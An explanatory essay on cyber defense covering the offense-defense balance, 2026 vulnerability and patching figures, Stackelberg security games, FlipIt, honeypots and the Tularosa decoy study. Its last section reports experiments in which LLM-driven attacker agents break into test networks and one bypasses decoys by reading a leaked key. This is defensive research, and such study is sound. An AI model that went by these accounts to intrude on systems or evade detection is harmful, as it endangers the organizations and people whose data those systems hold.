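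Chismon recommends that defenders start by using AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts, and judge any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, the parts company might let an agent block one suspicious login but not rewrite the firewall's rules. Reversibility may be the most useful of the five, since defenders can improve it themselves. If administrators can undo a change within a minute, they have less reason to require approval beforehand.

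### Slayton and Healey on the balance

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University thinks that general claims about attackers and defenders make little sense. In a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. These values depend on who attacks whom and for what purpose, so she argues that people can judge the balance only for specific operations with specific goals.

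Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment program. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the program back by less than three months. Most of the money went to intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person rather than in writing. An attacker is free to choose any goal, but some goals are very expensive. Slayton notes that both sides valued the outcome far above what they spent, so a high cost doesn't rule out an attack. She attributes the apparent advantage of offense to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management. She accepts that a complex system favors the attacker for the reason in Anderson's example, but thinks that a well-run organization can make up for this, for instance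 by scanning for flaws and updating software continually.

Jason Healey of Columbia University defends a general claim. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, distinguishes five scales at which to assess the balance:

- a single system against a threat
- one attacker against one defender
- the back and forth between adversaries on networks
- campaigns of one state against another
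- all attackers and all defenders together

Healey thinks Slayton's work concerns one attacker and one defender. He compares drawing general lessons from Stuxnet to studying the world's car industry by looking at Rolls-Royce. Across the whole system, he thinks, offense has had the advantage for decades. A major reason is that attackers can reuse their work against many victims. In the SolarWinds attack, a single intrusion affected 18,000 companies.

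Healey and Slayton agree on more than this suggests. Healey also thinks the right question is under what conditions offense has the advantage, and his argument doesn't depend on Stuxnet having been cheap. In the example of the 1,000 shops, Slayton's approach would show that any given shop is probably safe today, while Healey's point is that at least one is almost certainly open to attack.

Slayton and Healey disagree about whether claims about the whole system are useful. Slayton says people should avoid such claims because they hide how operations differ and how differently each side values a given operation. Healey thinks people can measure the overall trend, for example by tracking cybercrime profits or comparing how hard it is to patch vulnerabilities with how hard it is to exploit them. Slayton mostly blames management for defenders' failures, while Healey blames an internet whose designers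 put availability before security and whose complexity only a well-resourced "one percent" of organizations might master.

Healey seems to be right about attacks that work on many victims at once, since society bears the total loss whatever each victim's chances were. But his measures can give conflicting results, which supports Slayton's doubts about a single balance. Defenders detected about a quarter of breaches within days in 2016 and nearly 70 percent by 2020. Healey suspects that much of this increase came from ransomware, which victims can't fail to notice, rather than from better defense. The disagreement also affects which remedies to pursue, since better management helps one organization at a time, whereas Healey wants defenses that protect many at once, such as Windows Update.

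### Organizations that install fixes slowly

For organizations outside Healey's one percent, a published fix can make things worse at first. Attackers can learn from it where the flaw is, as they did in the attacks on six Firefox releases. A company that installs the fix the same day is safer than before, but one that waits until next quarter is exposed to everyone who can study the fix, not only to attackers who had found the flaw themselves. Healey cites research that found attackers have the advantage until a patch appears, lose it while defenders are installing the patch, and regain it once that effort fades.

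Defenders have little time to install patches. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). If the parts company installs patches on the first of every month, attackers will often have started using a flaw before the next patching day. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses.

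Attacks on OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, show how these constraints affect small organizations. On 8 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in the software and then put deliberately vulnerable copies online in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. A clinic with no security staff would have had about a day to learn of the flaws and protect its server, and it needed someone else to install the fixes. Keeping the flaws secret would not have made the clinic safe, because attackers could have found them on their own.

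### Finding and fixing in 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organizations can now give flaws an official number, which also raises the count without any change in the software. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, so about two-fifths of the year's flaws were recorded after August.

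Meanwhile the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total, from 670 to about 1,400. Other counts show a smaller increase. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalog of flaws that it knows attackers have used. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that additions to this catalog rose 37 percent while recorded flaws rose 105 percent. By late November the increase in additions was 45 percent, with 324 compared with 224, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The catalog is incomplete, and it included none of the eight OpenEMR flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use.

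Attackers probably used at least a third more flaws than in 2025, and perhaps twice as many. These figures don't measure the number of attacks, since attackers may use one flaw against a single victim or a million. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

One reason may be that finding a flaw is easier than building a reliable attack on it. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. VulnCheck also reviews the exploit code that people publish. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that AI was increasing the amount of this code, but that fakes were common and many entries contained no exploit. This may change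 quickly. In December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI alters the risks for all organizations.

The large number of fixes burdens defenders even if attackers use few of the flaws. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 fixes a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, and attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Administrators could ignore nearly all the others if they knew which ones attackers would use, but attackers choose later. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so 14 times as many fixes don't take 14 times as long to install. But an update that changes more code can break more things, which is a reason to test it longer.

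When a flaw is in somebody else's software, the finder also has to wait for the maintainers to fix it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, only about 4 percent had a fix. The share may rise, because maintainers may not have had time to deal with recent reports. Still, the low share is consistent with Chismon's argument. Mozilla's quick repairs don't contradict that argument, since Mozilla was fixing its own code.

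The gap could close by itself. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, expect the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Maintainers could then catch up, provided new code doesn't introduce flaws at the same rate.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to respond to flaws before they could fix them. Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, and found two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. But word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites could apply the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according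 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

These organizations used their control of the terrain to make their sites unreachable, which kept attackers from exploiting them but caused some of the disruption that an attack might have caused. Chismon thinks people have to make and answer for decisions of this kind. This one was easier than many because the organizations could restore access whenever they liked.

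By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation. Enough websites may have installed the fixes or restricted access in time, or attackers may have been slower than people had feared. Attackers were using working exploits within five days of the fixes' release, so a website that waited for its monthly patching day was relying on them to choose other targets.

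## Randomizing where limited defenses go

Being able to choose the time and place of an attack helps an attacker most when the defender is predictable. If the parts company's administrators read the server logs every Monday, a thief can break in on Tuesday and have almost a week before anyone looks. If they can spare only one day a week, they can take away much of this advantage by choosing the day at random.

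Game theorists study randomized defenses with the Stackelberg security game, in which the defender first commits to a randomized plan, and the attacker observes it and picks the best target. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied competition between two firms in the 1930s.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. A thief can take 10 from the first or 5 from the second, but nothing from whichever is guarded, and the defender loses whatever the thief takes. If the guard always stands at the first target, the thief takes 5 from the second.

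Now let the guard stand at the first target with probability *c* and at the second the rest of the time. The thief expects 10 × (1 − *c*) from the first target and 5 × *c* from the second, and picks whichever is larger. The defender does best by making the two equal:

10 × (1 − *c*) = 5 × *c*, so *c* = 2/3.

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two targets each day, and the targets are worth 10 and 5 to a thief if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the guard always protects the first, the thief can take the second and gain 5. If the guard instead chooses at random each morning, with a two-thirds chance of protecting the first target and a one-third chance of protecting the second, either target yields the thief 3.33 on average, a third less. Choosing by coin toss would leave the first target worth 5 on average, which is no better for the guard than never moving.

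Randomizing still works if the thief watches the guard for a year. The thief can learn that the guard spends two days in three at the first target, but that doesn't help in choosing a target, because the expected take is 3.33 at either one. The defender could even publish the odds, as long as each day's draw stays secret.

| Plan | Thief's average gain, knowing only the plan | Thief's average gain, also seeing where the guard is today |
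|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first target | 5 | 5 |
| Always guard the second target | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 7.5 |
| Guard the first two-thirds of the time | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The right-hand column shows how randomizing can backfire. A thief who sees the guard before choosing takes the unguarded target, which is sometimes the valuable one, so the defender would do better to keep the guard at the first target. The same figures apply to a thief who can rob both targets at once, since that thief also gets whatever is unguarded. Randomizing helps here only if the thief has to pick one target before seeing where the guard is that day.

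### The general game

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which a defender has *m* resources, such as guards or dogs, to protect *n* targets. The defender gives each target *t* a coverage probability *c*ₜ, the chance that a resource is there when the attack comes. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is covered and one for each side if it isn't. One side's gain doesn't have to equal the other's loss. In the paper's example, an attack on an uncovered target gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20, and an attack on a covered one gives the attacker −10 and the defender 5.

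If *a*ₜ is the attacker's payoff at a covered target and *a*′ₜ the payoff at an uncovered one, and *d*ₜ and *d*′ₜ are the same for the defender, then an attack on *t* gives them on average

*A*ₜ = *c*ₜ*a*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)*a*′ₜ and *D*ₜ = *c*ₜ*d*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)*d*′ₜ.

The defender's problem is to choose *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ so as to

maximize *D*ₛ, where *s* is the target with the largest *A*ₜ,

subject to 0 ≤ *c*ₜ ≤ 1 for every target and *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *m*.

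The defender looks for the plan that gives the best outcome after the attacker has made the best reply to it, within the resources available. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers. This is reasonable because the defender can usually bring about that choice by changing the plan very slightly.

With the payoffs above, an attack stops being worthwhile once coverage reaches 75 percent, because −10 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25 = 0. So a defender can sometimes deter an attack without guarding anything all the time, but only if the attacker loses something by being caught. In the two-target example, the thief loses nothing by being caught and therefore always attacks.

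How much a good allocation gains over a crude one depends on the payoffs. In one randomly generated game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), the best allocation reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80 percent compared with spreading coverage evenly. In the two-target example, the reduction is only a third.

### From eight terminals to a million targets

A computer can solve a small game by listing every way to assign the guards, but this becomes impossible as the game grows. There are 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets. DOBSS, the algorithm that Los Angeles airport first used, needed such a list. When Kiekintveld and colleagues tested it with five guards, it ran out of memory beyond about 20 targets.

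"Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games" avoids listing every possible assignment of guards to targets. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it is covered, so a plan needs just one number per target, the probability that it is covered. A second step turns these probabilities into actual schedules. The paper's fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, applies when coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It adds coverage step by step to the targets that most attract the attacker until the guards run out.

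Suppose four targets are worth 10, 5, 4 and 1 to an attacker when unguarded and nothing when guarded, and there is one guard. The algorithm first covers the best target until it is worth only 5, which takes half of the guard's time. It then covers the top two until both are worth 4, at 60 and 20 percent coverage. The remaining fifth of the guard's time is too little to bring the top three down to 1, so the algorithm divides it among them in the ratio that keeps their values equal. Their final coverage is 64, 27 and 9 percent, which leaves each worth 3.64. The guard never visits the last target because it is worth only 1 even unguarded. Dividing the guard's time in proportion to value would have left the best target worth 5.

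ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets in seconds and, in a single trial, one with a million targets and 10,000 resources in an hour and a half. Restrictions on where each defender can go make the problem harder. An air marshal, for example, has to fly home, so each assignment must be a tour of connected flights. If the only possible tours cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, any plan that splits one marshal between flights 1 and 3 also covers flight 2 every time. According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the best exact method for such schedules could handle 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day, so planners at that scale have to accept approximate solutions.

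### Attackers who don't watch

In the model, the attacker knows the defender's plan, but watching takes time and some attackers won't bother. Those attackers choose without seeing the plan, as if both sides moved at once. In general, this can change what the defender should do. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small game in which a player gets 2.5 by committing to a half-and-half mix, but only 1 if both sides move at once.

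Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games, the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, the best plan to commit to is also a best reply in the simultaneous game, where the attacker can't observe the plan first. Airport patrols that cover one terminal at a time meet this condition. The researchers also generated random games that didn't meet it, and in those the best plan to commit to was almost always still a best reply in the simultaneous game.

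The agreement often failed when the attacker could hit several targets at once. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to computers, because an attacker can send the same exploit to a thousand shops in a minute. The theory fits best when each attack takes separate effort, or when an attempt at one target would alert the others.

### Airports, flights and harbors

The first known use of this theory in daily security work was at Los Angeles International Airport. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the program, ARMOR, which since August 2007 had chosen which inbound roads got vehicle checkpoints and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrolled. The police had previously rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, but they never used the same one two days in a row, a pattern a patient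 observer could have exploited.

A related program, IRIS, came into limited use in October 2009 to assign armed federal air marshals to international flights. Rating every flight in one week's test data would have required 10,284 payoff values, so its designers had officials rate general attributes of flights instead, which required 114 values. A third program, PROTECT, scheduled the US Coast Guard's patrols in the port of Boston.

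ARMOR has the most published evidence. Checkpoints found four drug offenses in the 15 months before the program and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, partly because the number of checkpoints changed. The figures are also weak evidence of deterrence, because drivers carrying drugs differ from terrorists who have studied the patrols, and a checkpoint that scared offenders away would have found fewer offenses.

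In simulations with the airport's own payoffs, three dog teams following ARMOR's plan did better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. The simulated attackers chose exactly as the theory predicts, so the results support the mathematics but don't show whether real attackers behave that way.

Jain and colleagues decided against a field trial. It would have required switching between old and new schedules for perhaps a year, with the number of attackers, the economy and world politics all staying the same. Attackers who watched the schedules change might also have behaved differently from those facing one steady plan. Jain and colleagues considered the police's continued use of the program perhaps the most conclusive evidence in its favor, and according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020) the police kept it for ten years. But the program also saved officers from making schedules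 by hand, which would be reason enough to keep it even if it didn't improve security.

The evidence for the other two is thinner. The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally and disclosed no details. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that PROTECT eliminated patterns in Boston's patrols and sent more boats to high-value sites. This confirms that the schedules changed as intended, but not that any attacker noticed. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) observes that computer scientists' usual tests, such as running times and proofs that a solution is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether such a system works.

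Terrorist attacks are too rare to settle the matter. Inside Science argues that deterrence is the most important effect of security, since guards seldom catch anyone smuggling a bomb, but catches would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to try. The article also notes that some terrorists don't fear capture and that even a failed attack spreads fear. A guarded target may therefore still be worth something to them, and a model that sets its value to zero would overstate what the guard achieves.

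### Alerts, audits and network checks

Computer defenders face similar shortages, and they see hostile activity often enough to learn from it. Suppose the parts company's administrators can read 100 alerts a day, while the payroll server and the web server each produce 100. An attack sets off one alert on the server it hits. If that alert goes unread, the attacker gains 10 from the payroll server or 5 from the web server. This is the two-target game again. If the administrators always read the payroll alerts first, an attacker can hit the web server and gain 5 with no risk that the alert will be read. Reading 67 payroll alerts and 33 web alerts, chosen at random, reduces the attacker's average gain to about 3.33.

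This assumes that an administrator who reads the right alert recognizes the attack. If that happens only 70 percent of the time, the best plan is to read 81 payroll alerts and 19 web alerts, and the attacker gains 4.33 on average. Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. If these raise the number of web server alerts from 100 to 300, the attacker gains 4.29 on average under the best plan, even when administrators recognize every attack whose alert they read.

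A ranking of alerts like the one Uetz and colleagues tested can do much better than reading alerts at random when attackers don't adapt to it. But an attacker who knows how the ranking works will try to make their alerts rank low, so the administrators should spend some of their time on a random sample of low-ranked alerts.

Audits deter people by penalizing those who are caught. Suppose a clerk at the company could sell a customer's record for $500 but would lose a job worth $50,000 if caught. If managers check each use of the records with probability *c*, selling pays only when 500 × (1 − *c*) is more than 50,000 × *c*. Checking just over 1 percent of uses is enough to deter a clerk who reasons this way. The same rate would hardly deter an anonymous outsider, who has no job to lose. Random audits therefore work best against insiders, whom firewalls and passwords do little to stop.

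When a defender inspects network traffic, the game also includes the attacker's choice of route. In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, an attacker travels through a city's streets to a target, and the attack fails if there is a checkpoint anywhere on the route. The parts company could place a device that inspects data packets in the same way. If three separate, equally good routes lead to the payroll, one device moved among them at random stops a third of the attacks. If all three routes pass through one link, a device on that link inspects every attack. Changing the network so that the routes meet can therefore stop more attacks than the best random placement on the original network.

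Researchers have also used these games to decide where to place decoys, as *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using them to oversee AI systems.

### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

A defender who acts after a break-in can still limit the harm if the attack is continuing. In *FlipIt* (2012), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, most of whom worked for the security company RSA, analyzed a contest of this kind. RSA had suffered a major intrusion in 2011. In the game, two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty, and neither can see who is in control without moving. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average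 penalty per unit of time.

Suppose the parts company can regain its web server by rebuilding it from a clean copy. Each rebuild costs the company as much as one day of control is worth, and each break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of 1.5 days. If both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point, in equilibrium the company rebuilds every 3 days and the attacker breaks in every 4.5. The attacker holds the server a third of the time, but the break-ins cost as much as that control is worth.

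The company can do better by committing to a slightly faster schedule. A break-in at a random moment lasts on average half the time between rebuilds. If the company rebuilds a little more often than every 3 days, the average break-in lasts less than 1.5 days, so the attacker loses money on each one and, if rational, gives up. The company then keeps control all the time while spending about as much as before, so its score roughly doubles, from a third to almost two-thirds.

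This works only if the attacker can't find out when the rebuilds happen. An attacker who knows that the company rebuilds at midnight every third day can break in at five past and hold the server almost without interruption. Password thieves can always tell when a reset has happened, because the old password stops working. Against such attackers, Van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals, drawn so that the chance of a rebuild in the next hour is always the same and knowing the time of the last one doesn't help. But a break-in then lasts on average as long as the whole mean interval, so the company has to rebuild every 1.5 days on average, instead of every 3, to make break-ins unprofitable.

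An attacker's second break-in is often much easier than the first. If the rebuilt server still has the same flaw and repeating the exploit takes only a tenth of a day, the defender would have to rebuild more often than every five hours to drive the attacker out, even on a regular schedule, and would spend about five times what the server is worth. Rebuilding helps mainly when it removes the flaw or costs very little. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore favor virtual machines, simulated computers that administrators can restore from a clean copy far more cheaply than physical ones.

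*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources, and its result depends on whether the attacker needs only one of them. With three servers, and each side moving at random times and equally often on each, the defender should reset the servers independently if the attacker has to hold all three at once. An attacker who takes all three together then has control a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if the defender also resets all three together.

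If the attacker needs only one server, the advice is reversed. Against an attacker who takes servers one at a time, a defender who resets all three together has full control a quarter of the time, while one who resets them independently has it only an eighth of the time. So a company should change its keys together when any one of them is enough for the attacker, and at separate times when the attacker needs them all. Good timing helps the defender in both cases, but the defender is still much worse off when the attacker needs only one success.

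### Wrong guesses about the attacker

All of these plans use numbers that the defender has to guess. Los Angeles police relied on experts' estimates of what terrorists wanted. In the two-target example, suppose the second target is really worth 8 instead of 5. An attacker who knows this attacks the second target and gains 5.33 on average, compared with 4.44 if the defender had known the true value. Even with the wrong estimate, randomizing does better than always guarding the first target, which would let the attacker gain 8.

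Designers can account for several kinds of attacker by assigning each its own payoffs and probability, for example 20 percent for well-funded terrorists and 80 percent for amateurs. Other methods use ranges of payoffs or, as in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), attitudes to risk. A defender who faces many attacks can also learn from them. *VCAO* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Balcan and colleagues that the defender's total shortfall while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies attacks whose intensity changes over time.

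Real attackers also make mistakes. *PROTECT* describes how the Boston system replaced the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal response model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the chance of an attack on a target is proportional to exp(*λA*ₜ). If *λ* is zero, the attacker picks at random, and as *λ* increases, the attacker picks the best target more reliably.

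When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, the attacker's mistakes can't hurt a defender who uses the best random mix. In the two-target example, that mix holds the thief to an average of 3.33 at most, whichever target he chooses. The defender may be able to do better by exploiting the mistakes. If *λ* is 0.2, guarding the first target 78 percent of the time lowers the average loss to 3.19. But a fully rational thief would average 3.9 against that plan, so the defender risks losing 0.57 more for the chance to save 0.14.

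The case for behavioral models is stronger when the two sides' payoffs differ, because the attacker may then mistakenly choose a target that matters much more to the defender. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that such models improved the defender's results in experiments with both novices and security experts playing the attacker.

### Flaws that nobody can list

The biggest obstacle to using Stackelberg games against the defender's dilemma is that they require a list of targets. The police know that the airport has eight terminals, but the parts company can't list the undiscovered flaws in its web server, and it would fix any flaws it could list instead of guarding them at random.

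Defenders who can't list every flaw can instead list what attackers want or where they have to pass. The payroll is a known target even if the flaw that leads to it is unknown, and a person reading payroll alerts may notice an attack that uses a zero-day. But guarding a target helps only if the guard recognizes the attack. If a guard catches only 17 percent of attacks, as Canale's alert system did with unfamiliar types, a target worth 10 is still worth 8.3 to an attacker under constant guard. If the only other target is worth 5, the first remains more attractive, so the guard should always stay there rather than randomize.

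Defenders can also list the places where flaws might be. *VCAO* applies a Stackelberg game to the search for flaws in the core of an operating system. It builds on the method of Mythos Preview's testers, who ranked files before searching them. A predictable ranking can help attackers in the same way as a predictable patrol, by showing them which files the defender will probably skip. Searching some files at random would reduce this advantage.

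Searching code differs from guarding a terminal because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the searcher moves on, which favors the defender. But a search can miss flaws, as Mozilla's scans missed the one in the Firefox sandbox. A searched file may therefore still be valuable to an attacker, and the defender can only estimate how valuable when deciding where to search next.

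## Decoys and moving targets

An attacker who practices on a private copy of the target's software can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. Decoys and moving-target defense make that practice less useful. A decoy is a fake item on the defender's network that the attacker's copy doesn't contain. Moving-target defense changes a system's details at random, so what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Both methods force the attacker to do some of the guessing on the defender's machines, where somebody may be watching, although neither removes any flaws.

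### False systems and false passwords

A decoy, or honeypot, can be a whole computer, a file or a login, as long as it has no legitimate use. The parts company could leave a file of false payroll passwords on its web server and have the payroll system raise an alarm if anyone tries one.

An early case involved Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. In 1986 he found that an intruder was searching them for military secrets, but the intruder never stayed connected long enough for the telephone companies to trace the call. Stoll's group invented a missile-defense project and filled a directory with fake documents about it. The intruder stayed connected to read them, which helped investigators trace him to Hanover in West Germany. A stranger in Pittsburgh later wrote to the laboratory asking for documents mentioned only in the fake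 files.

A low-interaction decoy answers network scans as a real computer would, but no exploit works on it. A high-interaction decoy is a working system that an intruder can break into and explore while the defender watches. It reveals much more about the intruder's methods but takes more work to run safely. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) notes that attackers tend to believe decoys are real, even when they see evidence to the contrary, because most things on a network are real.

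*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to stolen password files. Even if a website stores only scrambled passwords, a thief who has the file can scramble millions of guesses and look for matches. The paper proposed storing several false passwords, or honeywords, with each user's real one. A thief who recovers them all can't tell which is real. A separate computer, the honeychecker, records which password is real and raises an alarm when somebody tries to log in with a honeyword.

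If each account has 19 honeywords, a thief who picks one of the 20 passwords at random sets off the alarm 95 percent of the time. The thief's odds are better if the real password stands out, for example because it contains the user's name and birthday. Honeywords do nothing against a thief who gets the real password from the clerk by email.

Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because harmless activity rarely reaches them, so few of their alarms are false. At Axelsson's site, which had two intrusions a day, only 1.4 percent of the detector's alarms were real. Suppose a decoy there catches 10 percent of intrusions, or about six a month, and an employee sets it off by accident once a month. Six out of seven alarms would then be real. But the decoy would still miss 90 percent of intrusions, so a month without alarms does not show that the network is clean.

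### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested decoys on professional red teamers, people whom organizations hire to attack their own networks. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how the attacks went.

Each of 139 participants spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real computers. For some of them, the network also contained 50 low-interaction decoys. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network. They assigned people to these four groups at random. The analysis covers 123 participants, because the researchers dropped one session with data problems, another that started late and one person who didn't fit the selection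 criteria.

The participants played a spy group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without endangering later operations. The researchers set no single goal, such as stealing a certain file, and measured progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and the participants' own reports. They also counted alerts from the decoys and later ran the recorded traffic through an intrusion detection program. Several machines had a well-known Windows flaw that the EternalBlue exploit uses, which gave the researchers a common attack to compare.

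| Measure | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each person reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks per person, on average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| People whose screens showed an EternalBlue success | 14 of 34 | 7 of 28 | 10 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

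Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits, and the 
difference was large. The number of people who got EternalBlue to work differed much less between the groups. Screen recordings showed 13 people stealing valuable files from the networks without decoys and six from those with them. This last difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

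When decoys were present, 52 percent of the commands that included a machine's address targeted a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is about what one would expect from people who couldn't tell the difference. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

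Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. This is the most useful result for a defender, but it depends on how the participants worked. A single packet sent to a decoy triggered an alert, so scanning the whole network was enough to set one off. A spy who already knew which machine to attack might never have touched a decoy. The study had no live defenders, so it did not test whether anyone would have acted on the warning in time.

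Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys work best when attackers know that deception is present. Participants who faced decoys set off their first alert after 12 minutes on average if they had been warned and 21 minutes if they hadn't, apparently because the warned participants went looking for the deception. Warned participants also aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but it could equally mean that the warning helped people avoid the decoys. Where there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist.

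The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that decoys still work on people who suspect them, much as a randomized patrol still works when the attacker knows the odds. The evidence that a warning adds to the effect is weaker. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the pairwise comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. The participants also had only one day, although more than half said such a job normally takes a week or longer, and they risked nothing by being careless.

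A smaller body of work supports the same conclusion. *The Moonraker Study*, another controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on the computers themselves kept participants from completing an assigned data theft.

### Decoys against AI intruders

An AI agent might be easier to deceive than a person because it acts on the text it receives, or harder because it doesn't get curious or frustrated. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. About 90 percent of its commands went to decoys. This suggests that decoys help, but if they made no difference, both thefts would still have fallen in the ten runs without them about 6 percent of the time.

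Later experiments show that the placement of decoys matters a great deal. *AgentTrap* (2026) adds false web addresses that ordinary visitors never use and sends misleading replies to any agent that requests them, but the real flaw stays reachable. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that attacks still succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent without the decoys.

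Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026) shows how an agent can bypass decoys. A small language model attacked a mock records service that leaked its real access key on a debugging page. In both runs with decoys, the model ignored them all, read the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then tested another small model 20 times under each of three conditions. The model exported the records every time when the page leaked the real key, and never when the page was removed. When the page showed a false key instead, the model never got the records, and in 19 of the 20 runs it tried the false key and the defense cut it off.

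Fixing the leak accounted for all of the prevention, and the false key added only detection. Experiments that compare decoys with no defense at all can therefore mislead. But defenders can fix only the leaks they know about, and the main argument for decoys is that they help against flaws nobody has found yet.

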